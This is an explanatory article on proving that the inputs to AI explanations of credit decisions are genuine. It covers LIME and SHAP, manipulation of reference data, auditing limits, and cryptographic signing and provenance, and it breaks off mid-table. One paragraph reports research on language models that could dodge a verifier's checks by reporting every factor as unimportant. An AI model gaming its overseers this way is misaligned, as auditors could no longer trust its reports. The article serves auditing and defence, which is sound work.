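# Proving that the inputs to an AI explanation are genuine

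## What an explanation is computed from

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model gave a particular output. For models that score people, it usually consists of a number for each feature of the person's record, such as income or late payments, showing how much that feature contributed to the result. Most modern models are too complex for anyone to read these numbers directly from them, so separate software computes them afterwards from the model and several other inputs. Swapping or altering any of those inputs changes the explanation, which can then be misleading but still look normal. Engineers and cryptographers have proposed ways to prove that the inputs are genuine, including signed records, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

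Suppose a lender's model scores a loan applicant at 602, when 620 would have passed. The lender refuses the loan in a letter giving two reasons, a recent late payment and heavy use of existing credit. In the United States, Regulation B requires the lender to give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the CFPB (the federal consumer finance regulator), requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant ("length of residence" is enough). According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

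The applicant (the recipient of the explanation) reads a few short phrases, which the lender (the provider) computed from much more information.

### Five inputs and where they come from

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write an explanation as $g(f, x)$, where $g$ is the explanation method, $f$ the model and $x$ the case. That is enough for surveying attacks, which is their purpose. Anyone who wants to prove something about an explanation has to write out what the short form leaves inside $g$:

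$$e = g(f, x, B, r, s)$$

| Input | In the loan case | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, the model | The formula or trained model that produced the 602 | The lender, or a firm that sells scoring models |
| $x$, the record | Income, late payments, credit in use | The applicant, a credit bureau, the lender's own files |
| $B$, the reference data | Other applicants, with whom the method compares this one | The lender, often from past applications |
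| $r$, the random draws | Numbers that decide which variations of the record the software tries | The lender's software |
| $s$, the settings | How many variations to try, how many reasons to print | The lender's analysts, or the software's defaults |

The lender supplies or handles the input in every row. Lenders often train $f$ on data from their own past and current customers, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper written at the bank Wells Fargo. Only $x$ comes largely from outside the lender, and it still passes through the lender's systems before the model scores it.

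The law also gives applicants some ability to check this input. A lender that relied on information from outside its own files must say so. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant who sees a late payment that never happened can object, but nobody can check the reference data from memory in the same way.

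### LIME

Two methods recur throughout the literature, and they use the five inputs differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model may be hopelessly complicated overall and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make $N$ variations of $x$ by switching some of its features off at random.
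2. Run the model on each variation $z$ and note the output $f(z)$.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x$: $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
4. Fit a linear model $h$ to the outputs, using at most $K$ features, so that the weighted squared error is as small as possible.

In symbols, with $z'$ for the list of which features are on and off in $z$, step 4 minimises

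$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - h(z')\big)^2$$

over all linear models with no more than $K$ non-zero weights. In practice a standard selection procedure, the lasso, picks the $K$ features and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. Those weights are the explanation.

Here $N$, $\sigma$, $K$ and $D$ are all settings, and someone has to choose them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention $N = 5000$ in one timing example and hold $K$ constant, leaving other values to future work. (For a loan record there is a further choice. "Switching off" someone's income means putting another income in its place, and that value has to come from somewhere, so reference data enter LIME too.)

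Researchers disagree about how much the random draws matter. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, since distant, less relevant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. If the sampling does add significant uncertainty for a given model, the draws are worth protecting. Software generates them from a starting number called the seed. A lender free to choose the seed could rerun LIME with different seeds until an awkward feature dropped out of the top $K$.

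### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP takes the model's output for this applicant, subtracts the model's average output on the reference data, and divides the difference among the features.

Suppose we know only some of the applicant's features, the set $S$. Fill in the others from each person in $B$ in turn, run the model each time and average:

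$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}})$$

With no features known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction on $B$. With all of them known it is $f(x)$. Now reveal the applicant's features one at a time and record how far $v$ moves when feature $i$ appears. The size of the move can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For $M$ features that gives

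$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

which is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The values always add up: $f(x) = v(\emptyset) + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$. (Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. Filling in the rest from $B$, whatever the known features are, is their approximation for features that are independent of each other.)

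The sum runs over subsets of the features, and twenty features have just over a million subsets. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use a random sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that this is the only rule of its kind that meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem covers only how to divide the difference once $v$ is chosen, and $v$ depends on $B$. Two lenders with different choices of $B$ can both follow the rule and send the same applicant different reasons, so uniqueness is a weaker reason to trust SHAP values than people sometimes assume.

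### The same applicant, two sets of reasons

A linear model makes this easy to see. If $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and the features are independent, revealing feature $i$ always moves the average by the same amount, in whatever order it comes. The SHAP value is then the weight times the applicant's distance from the reference mean:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{b}_i)$$

Say the lender's score starts at 700, loses 50 points for a late payment in the past year (1 for yes, 0 for no), and loses 60 times the share of the credit limit in use. Our applicant had a late payment and uses 80% of the limit, so the score is 700 − 50 − 48 = 602. Here is the explanation against two sets of reference data, which differ only in how many people had a late payment:

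| | 20% had a late payment | 90% had a late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in $B$ (mean credit use 50%) | 660 | 625 |
| Late payment | −50 × (1 − 0.2) = −40 | −50 × (1 − 0.9) = −5 |
| Credit use | −60 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −18 | −18 |
| Applicant's score | 602 | 602 |

Both columns add up exactly. In the first the late payment is the main reason for the refusal, and in the second it hardly figures. The model and the applicant are the same. (The sums work only if the starting point is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's statement of the linear case prints the constant $b$ there, which would give 642 in the first column.)

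An honest lender could produce either column. The CFPB commentary lets a lender compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, compare them with all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. Nair and colleagues compare the applicant with a single reference point, and say it is common to choose one at or near the best values of each feature. They consider something like the median more reasonable, and their method accepts any point where the lender would have approved.

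Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters on simulated credit files. In each of five runs, they compared 400 refused applicants with 50 people each who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random from that group or by picking those whom the model's decision trees sorted most like the applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for refusal in 32% of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it in only about 7%.

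One of their applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the credit limit. The gap between this applicant and the randomly drawn group was 1.76 in log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds that the borrower fails to pay). Late payments contributed 1.87, which other features partly offset, and credit use contributed −0.07. Everyone in the more similar group had been late with a payment, and average credit use was 27%. The gap to that group was nearly identical, but credit use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the swing was so large, so the case isn't typical. The 32% figure matters more. It comes from a simulation, but a reasonable analyst might choose either comparison group.

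Deliberate choices can change an explanation even more than innocent ones. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that selectively chosen reference data can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature without any change to the model.

### Who would want to cheat

The provider is the obvious party to suspect of falsifying an explanation. A lender whose model improperly relies on something such as a proxy for race has a strong motive to send out letters that blame late payments instead. In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attackers who can change the input, the model or the whole system. They rate the last as the strongest, and say it could be used, for example, to hide unfair or biased reasoning. A provider has this capability by default. This makes the problem awkward for security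 engineering, which normally protects a system's operator from other people.

An outside attacker has less access and different aims. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues describe one attacker who alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the explanation highlights a different region, and a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. Another changes the weights of a bank's fraud detector so that its explanations make fraudulent payments look normal. Most published attacks assume knowledge of the model's internals, so Pachl and colleagues think first of developers and malicious insiders, and only then of unusually capable end users.

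The people who supply data also have interests that can affect an explanation. A credit bureau that has mixed up two customers' files would prefer that the mistake not appear in a refusal letter. A firm that sells reference data along with a scoring model wants its customers' explanations to show no problems. The applicant also supplies part of $x$ and may overstate an income, but the purpose of that lie is to influence the decision, and a false explanation is a by-product. Noppel (2026), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier review, now gives dataset manipulation its own category.

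The right safeguard depends on which of these people it is meant to stop. For example, a lender that signs its own files protects them from a hacker, but this doesn't protect the applicant from the lender.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every proposal for protecting the inputs builds on three cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Under the standard hash function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. If the lender publishes the hash of its reference data in January, anyone who gets the file in June can hash it again and see whether even one digit has changed.

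A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. If the credit bureau signs the record "one late payment, March", anyone can check the signature with the bureau's public key. If the lender edits the record to "three late payments", the check fails, and the lender cannot make a new signature because it does not have the bureau's secret key.

A commitment binds someone to data that they keep hidden for now. Suppose the lender wants to fix its pass mark in advance without revealing it. Publishing the hash of "620" would reveal the mark, since anyone can hash every number from 300 to 850 to find the match. So the lender joins the 620 to a long random string, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Outsiders cannot recover the number from this hash, and the lender cannot later claim that the number was 640, because it would need another string that gives the same hash when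 joined to 640. To open the commitment, the lender reveals the number and the string. It can commit in the same way to its model, its reference data or the seed for its random draws.

These tools support three properties that are easy to confuse. Data have *authenticity* if they come from their claimed source. They have *integrity* if nobody has altered them since a stated moment. Their *provenance* is the record of where they came from and what people did to them. For example, it might show that someone drew the data from the 2025 applications on 3 March, removed loans under 5,000 dollars, and replaced missing incomes with the median.

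If a lender invents a reference file on Monday and publishes its hash on Tuesday, the file has integrity from Tuesday onwards but no authenticity. If the lender edits a genuine bureau record, the record has an authentic source but has lost its integrity. A file of real applicants, copied correctly but selected to make the model look good, would have both properties, and only an honest provenance record would show the selection. Integrity, authenticity and provenance do not guarantee that the data is true. If the bureau records a late payment that never happened and signs the record, the signature is still valid.

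### Three claims about one letter

When a lender says that its explanation is sound, it may be making any of three claims.

The first is that the inputs are genuine: $f$ is the model used to refuse this loan, $x$ is the record it scored, and $B$, $r$ and $s$ are what the lender says they are. If the lender keeps a second, unobjectionable model and runs SHAP on that one instead, every step of the calculation can be correct, but the letter will describe a model that wasn't used in the decision.

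The second is that the lender computed the explanation correctly from those inputs. Even if all the inputs are genuine, someone may delete an embarrassing line from the output or run a doctored version of the SHAP software. Commitments do not rule this out, since a lender can commit to one reference file and compute with another. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to close this gap. Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in a processor's hardware, of which program ran on which data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs.

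The third claim is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model in fact relied on. This can fail even when the first two claims hold. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that any method which explains a finished model from outside may diverge from what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME explains an image by the patches it contains, so it cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which is not specific to any patch. They also concede that a model which is highly nonlinear even close to $x$ may have no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring how well the linear fit matches the model on the sampled points and showing that figure to the user. But the figure is computed from the same model, samples and settings as the explanation, so a recipient who has only the lender's word for those cannot check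 the figure either.

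## Can explanations be checked from outside?

An applicant who is refused a loan has only the lender's word for how it decided, but applicants can check the lender's explanations together by comparing their letters. If one letter blames a late payment, and someone with the same late payment and an otherwise identical record got the loan, there is reason to doubt the explanation. An auditor can do this more systematically by submitting test cases and comparing the answers. This approach needs no special hardware or cryptography, and the lender can keep its model secret.

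Campaign groups test nightclubs for discrimination by sending several people who differ only in, say, skin colour. If the bouncer lets in some and not others, the group has the beginnings of a legal case. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, ask whether the same approach works on explanations. They mention researchers who used 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing as an example of what people can learn by pooling data.

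Outside testing works well when the question is only about decisions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Using more queries (up to 100) cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the network was not too small. Seeing the model's internal workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender refuses women more often than men can compare refusal rates without using explanations.

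Explanations are harder to test. When a lender tells an applicant "We refused you because of a late payment," it is partly making a claim about what it would have done in other cases, and the applicant sees only their own case.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan turn this difficulty into a piece of logic. Split each record into legitimate features $x_l$, such as income, and features $x_d$ that the provider does not want to admit using, such as sex. A model $f$ is innocent if changing $x_d$ alone never changes the decision:

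$$f(x_l, x_d) = f(x_l, x_d') \quad \text{for all } x_l, x_d, x_d'$$

Suppose a bouncer turns a woman away "because you have white shoes". She can check that her shoes are white and that she is still outside, but not that he turns away everyone with white shoes. Without that general rule, she learns nothing from the explanation.

A user can never expose a dishonest provider from one decision and one explanation, because some innocent model always fits both. Half of all possible innocent models give the decision the user received. This is because reversing every answer of an innocent yes-or-no model produces another innocent model, and exactly one of the two agrees with that decision.

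If two people have the same legitimate features but get different decisions, no innocent model could have made both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that every model that is not innocent has at least one such pair, because otherwise changing $x_d$ would never change a decision and the model would be innocent by definition. An auditor who tried every possible record would therefore always catch a discriminating provider, but even 24 features with two values each give about 16.8 million possible records.

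Real refusal letters are harder to contradict, because the argument assumes that an explanation states a complete rule, while a letter under Regulation B only lists the main reasons. If two applicants both had late payments and only one got the loan, a refusal letter citing late payments is not necessarily false, since the applicants may differ in income. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately assumed complete explanations, because a provider that can mislead people under that requirement can do so more easily without it.

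### How often contradictions turn up

To see how hard contradictory pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which has 24 features for each of 1,000 bank customers and labels them good or bad risks. They trained 30 small neural networks on it, with an average accuracy of 77%. They chose four features that a bank might want to hide: age, employment, sex and personal status, and being a foreigner. For each network, they took 50 customers who were not in its training data. They replaced each customer's four sensitive features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and noted whether the decision changed.

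The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. Swapping only one feature changed fewer decisions, ranging from 0.27% for sex and personal status to 2.27% for being a foreigner. In a separate test, setting one of the four features to a random value changed 8.09% of decisions. However, random values produce some odd customers, whom a bank might recognise as tests.

At 4.25% per pair, the chance that all $k$ pairs miss is $0.9575^k$, which falls to 1% at about 106 pairs. The paper gives 160, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% it states. For sex and personal status alone, an auditor would need about 1,700 pairs.

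Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little hope of detecting the deception, which seems right. But 106 pairs is not many for a regulator, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on individual applicants than against outside checks in general. The rate varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points, and it should be higher for models that discriminate more.

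Outside checks also face practical obstacles. A provider can limit the number of queries or ban people who send too many. An auditor needs a full list of the features, since two customers who look identical may differ in something the auditor cannot see.

### Locality

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the auditor a more demanding task, estimating what share of a provider's explanations are inaccurate. The auditor sees the decision and explanation for each of $n$ cases drawn at random from the population, but cannot pick the cases or look inside the model. A consumer group would be in roughly this position if $n$ random applicants sent in their letters.

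In their framework an explanation of case $x$ has two parts: a region $R_x$ around the case, and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model there. For example, the explanation might be that the lender refuses applicants who had a late payment in the past year and use over 70% of their credit limit. Those applicants are the region, and the rule is "refuse". The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

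$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big]$$

The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%, and estimates how many explanations have an error at least that large.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside the region it uses. *Locality*, written $\lambda$, is the share of the population in the smallest region that any of the explanations uses. If that region holds 1% of applicants, a sample of 10,000 will include about 100 of them. If it holds one in a million, the sample will probably include nobody from the region except the applicant whose explanation the auditor is checking. The lender could then have made the explanation up without the auditor being able to tell.

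Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove bounds in both directions. Their own auditing method splits the cases into two parts and checks the explanations in one against the decisions in the other. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs at most

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerance on the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimated share. In the other direction, for any auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations that defeat it. The auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if

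$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$, so halving the size of the regions about doubles the number of cases needed. The difficult part of the proof is showing that an auditor cannot get round this by combining weak clues from many regions.

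Locality tends to shrink as the number of features $d$ grows, because the people in a region have to resemble the applicant in every feature at once. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a point on the outer sphere is explained with a linear rule that holds within some ball around it, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 features, and about one in 94 billion with 24 features, more than ten times the number of people alive.

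The spheres are artificial, and loan records may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that when a table has few features, an auditor can check explanations from Anchors, a method that looks for a large region where the decision hardly changes. Their conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations therefore applies to models with many features, but not to every simple credit scorecard.

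SHAP falls outside their analysis because SHAP values don't come with a region where they should hold. An auditor can run statistical tests on SHAP's reference data, but only if the lender hands over a sample. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cover SHAP in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision left open. If the model may be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values rule out no such pattern, even when the provider is honest and recipients pool any finite number of explanations. A deep enough tree can reproduce all the pooled decisions and SHAP values and still give any answers on a fresh sample. This result concerns what recipients can rule out with certainty, so pooled explanations might still make some models more likely than others.

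SHAP values become informative if recipients know that the tree has limited depth. But recipients who see only decisions and explanations have to trust the provider's claim about that limit.

### When explanations make an audit easier

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its auditor can choose which cases to submit and, with the right kind of explanation, can find out from a single query whether a model uses a particular feature at all.

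This happens when the model is linear and the explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the closest record $x'$ that would have received the other decision. A linear model's decision depends on whether $w \cdot x + b$ is above or below zero. The shortest way across that boundary is straight along the weights, so

$$x' - x = t\,w$$

for some number $t$. If the postcode is the same in $x$ and $x'$, its weight is zero and the model ignores it. If the postcode differs, the model uses it.

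For decision trees, the explanation is the path that a case takes through the tree. If the feature being checked appears on the path, the auditor knows that the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes a value on the path to send the next case down a different branch. On a dataset of credit-card customers, this method needed 54 queries on average to discover that a tree of depth 15 used sex. Testing random pairs of customers who differed only in sex took 905 queries. The difference was smaller on a dataset about forests, where the two methods took 2 and 9 queries.

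The results differ because Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider answers truthfully. If the path includes sex, their auditor believes it and stops. The two set-ups differ in other ways, including who picks the cases, but one query is enough only if the auditor can trust the answer.

Yadav and colleagues also consider what happens without that assumption. They say no auditor can detect a provider that takes all its decisions and explanations from a different model, and they suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more samples than the explanations save. Checking an anchor to within a margin $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, while looking directly for a feature that matters in a share $\Delta$ of pairs takes on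 the order of $1/\Delta$. At 1%, leaving out constants, that is 10,000 samples against 100, so an auditor who suspects the provider of lying does better to ignore the anchors.

### Providers who know they are being audited

An auditor who ignores the explanations can still be misled if the provider gives the auditor different decisions from the ones its customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Japanese regulators who were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up.

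In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that a provider which knows what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest, as long as at least one fair model would look plausible to the auditor. The provider can simply give that model's answers. They therefore suggest that auditors privately collect cases with known outcomes, and treat answers that differ too much from those outcomes as a sign of manipulation.

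Godinot and colleagues instead hide which cases the auditor is checking. This matters because a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing just two answers in an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups. In their protocol, the provider first commits to its answers on a much larger set of cases. The auditor then looks up some of those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. Some of the auditor's queries are checks for which it already knows the model's real answer.

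In a calculation for a model trained on credit-card customers, a provider that wants to hide half the gap between men and women has to change 38 answers if it knows which cases the auditor will use, and about 152 if it does not. Keeping the cases secret therefore raises the chance of catching the provider with 50 check queries from 20% to 36%, though it would still escape nearly two times in three.

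A provider might also run the model on a different record from the one submitted. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect this, using 1,500 small models and substitute records chosen to be hard to detect. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Detection improved when the auditor could see the model's raw score, and improved further with access to its internal layers. So an auditor who sees only decisions may be unable to tell whether the model scored the right record.

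Auditors with limited budgets also have to decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. A verifier can test such a report by changing one part at a time. But if the verifier mostly checks the parts reported as important, a model can avoid scrutiny by reporting that every part is unimportant. Reserving a small share of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the report removes this incentive. Similarly, an auditor who examines only the reasons given in a lender's refusal letters will miss the ones left out.

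Pooling is also vulnerable, because some contributors may be working for the provider. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), auditors report over many rounds so that the honest ones can check each new report against past results. The paper also notes that cryptographic proofs of fairness can show that a computation was correct without showing that an auditor's inputs match the model's real answers.

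Le Merrer and Trédan had suggested a different approach in 2019, calling for researchers to adapt existing cryptographic protocols to explanations. Customers of a cloud storage company can use one such protocol to check that it still has their files, and similar ones let them check that a remote computer ran a program correctly. Le Merrer and Trédan knew of nobody who had adapted these to explanations, but several researchers have since done so. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) is about how someone with little computing power can verify a calculation of how much each piece of training data influenced a model, and a system called ExpProof attaches zero-knowledge proofs to LIME explanations.

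## The case for signed records

A simpler way to protect an explanation's inputs is to have the lender sign a record of them when it refuses a loan. The record identifies the model, credit report and reference data that went into the explanation, and gives the date and time. If the applicant complains a year later, an auditor can check the lender's files against this record. This takes only hashes and signatures, which software companies already use every day.

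Supporters of signed records think most disputes are about what a provider used and when. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) give this view some support in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*. They held two workshops with experts at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and came up with eight kinds of question an applicant might ask about an automated loan decision. Six are about the facts of the case: whether a human was involved, which data the lender used, which it ignored, where the data came from, and whether they were accurate and up to date. The other two are about fairness. The list reflects what experts expected people to ask, so it is weaker evidence than a count of real complaints.

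Signing a file adds almost no visible benefit until someone swaps the file. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes repeated conversations with software developers who already check hashes and ask what a signature would add. Nesbitt answers that a hash shows that a file has not changed since someone noted the hash, but not that it was the right file to begin with.

### Explanations built from records

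The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes one called PROV for writing such records. It has three basic concepts. An *entity* is a thing such as a loan application, a dataset or a trained model. An *activity* is something that happened, such as training the model. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for it. Links between them show, for example, that an activity used one entity and produced another.

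Huynh and colleagues used PROV in a demonstrator that they built with the ICO. One of its fictitious applicants rents a home in Arizona, earns $90,000 a year and wants to borrow $35,000 over 60 months. The record links the application to the applicant, the credit history to a credit agency, and a credit score of 700 to 704 to FICO, the company that produced it. From these data, the lender's model estimated a 35.4% chance that the borrower would not repay. The lender approves loans automatically below 20% and rejects them above 50%, so this one went to a loan officer. The record shows that the model recommended approval and that officer 112 refused the loan. (The officer is simulated too.)

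Because everything in the record is linked, software can trace backwards from the decision. For each type of question, the demonstrator has a query that finds the relevant part of the record and a template sentence that it fills with the results. If an applicant asks whether a computer alone made the decision, the demonstrator can generate a reply stating that an officer reviewed the recommendation and listing the documents the officer used.

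The demonstrator can answer all six factual questions but not the two about fairness, because people disagree on how to define fairness. It also does not explain the model. Huynh and colleagues point out that a record may show that the lender passed someone's income to the model without showing that the income affected the result. The lender still needs a method such as SHAP to assess that effect, and can add SHAP's inputs and output to the record.

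The follow-on project, PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions), covered credit cards and school places. King's College London's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* hosts these demonstrators alongside the loan one. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), by Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, describes how the demonstrators work. The program that makes the decisions sends its data to a separate explanation service, which builds the PROV record only when someone asks for an explanation. Writing the software for an explanation took as little as two hours per sentence. The team used fixed sentence patterns because generative AI can produce false statements, which would be unacceptable in a legally required explanation.

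PROV only sets out how to describe what happened. A lender could edit its logs before anyone asks for an explanation, and the resulting record would look normal. Preventing this requires signatures.

### Signed models and datasets

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing AI models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing software hashes each of the model's files and signs a list of the hashes. The files can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings and datasets, so a lender could sign its model, reference data and SHAP settings together. The signature is a separate file, so the lender does not have to alter or repackage the originals.

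The signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary pair of keys, or Sigstore, an open-source service. Sigstore confirms who the signer is through an existing online account, issues a short-lived certificate, and lists the signature in a public log, so the signer doesn't have to protect a secret key for years.

Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it.

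Fewer organisations check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up checks by hand when they download a model to run it, although Red Hat sells software with a tool for this. Records of datasets are further behind. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of the 1.92 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face name their training datasets in the field provided. These figures cover publicly shared models, which would rarely include a lender's own scoring model, so they show that the tools are ready but not how many lenders use them.

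A signature covers only the exact files that the signer hashed. If a lender buys a signed model and trains it further, or compresses it to run faster, it has to hash and sign the result again, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about the difference between the signed model and the one that runs when a language model's weights have been rounded to save memory.

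Signatures also provide little evidence of how a file was made. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), Nesbitt points out that when a site that distributes software libraries signs every upload, a malicious file uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Developers can add a signed statement of the file's origin, including the source code and the automated process that built it. A stolen token alone is then not enough to produce a convincing statement, though an intruder who controls the build process can still publish a malicious file.

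### Linking the steps

A model is the product of many steps, and someone could interfere with any of them. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel that signs a record of each step and links it to the ones before. Suppose the lender makes its scoring model in three steps:

1. It collects last year's applications and removes loans under 5,000 dollars.
2. It trains a model on the remaining applications.
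3. It adjusts the model for a new type of loan.

At each step, Atlas hashes the input and output files, records what the software did, and signs the result. Each record after the first also contains the hash of the previous record. If the lender later wants to claim that it never removed the small loans, it has to change the record for step 1. That changes the record's hash, which no longer matches the one stored in the record for step 2. Correcting the record for step 2 would cause the same mismatch with the record for step 3.

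An auditor who receives the finished model first checks the signatures and hashes, then checks whether each step ran as expected, and finally traces the chain back as far as necessary. Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on the further training of two existing language models.

Atlas is designed for the possibility that the company making the model is dishonest and could, for example, leave a dataset out of its list. It therefore collects records during the work instead of relying on the company's later account, and runs the work inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Without that hardware, the chain of records would show only that the company had not changed its account since signing it. Atlas also depends on trusting whoever runs the log that stores the records.

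### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The log uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines many hashes into one. In a toy version, we can replace the real hash function with a rule that combines two numbers $a$ and $b$ by keeping the last two digits of $3a + 7b$. Suppose the lender issues four explanations in a day, and the hashes of their records are 12, 45, 83 and 27.

The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, and we keep the last two digits, 51. The second pair gives 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438, so we keep 38. Combining 51 and 38 in the same way gives 3 × 51 + 7 × 38 = 419, so we keep 19. The lender sends this last number, called the *root*, to the regulator that evening.

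Months later, the lender edits the third record, and its hash changes from 83 to 84:

| | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
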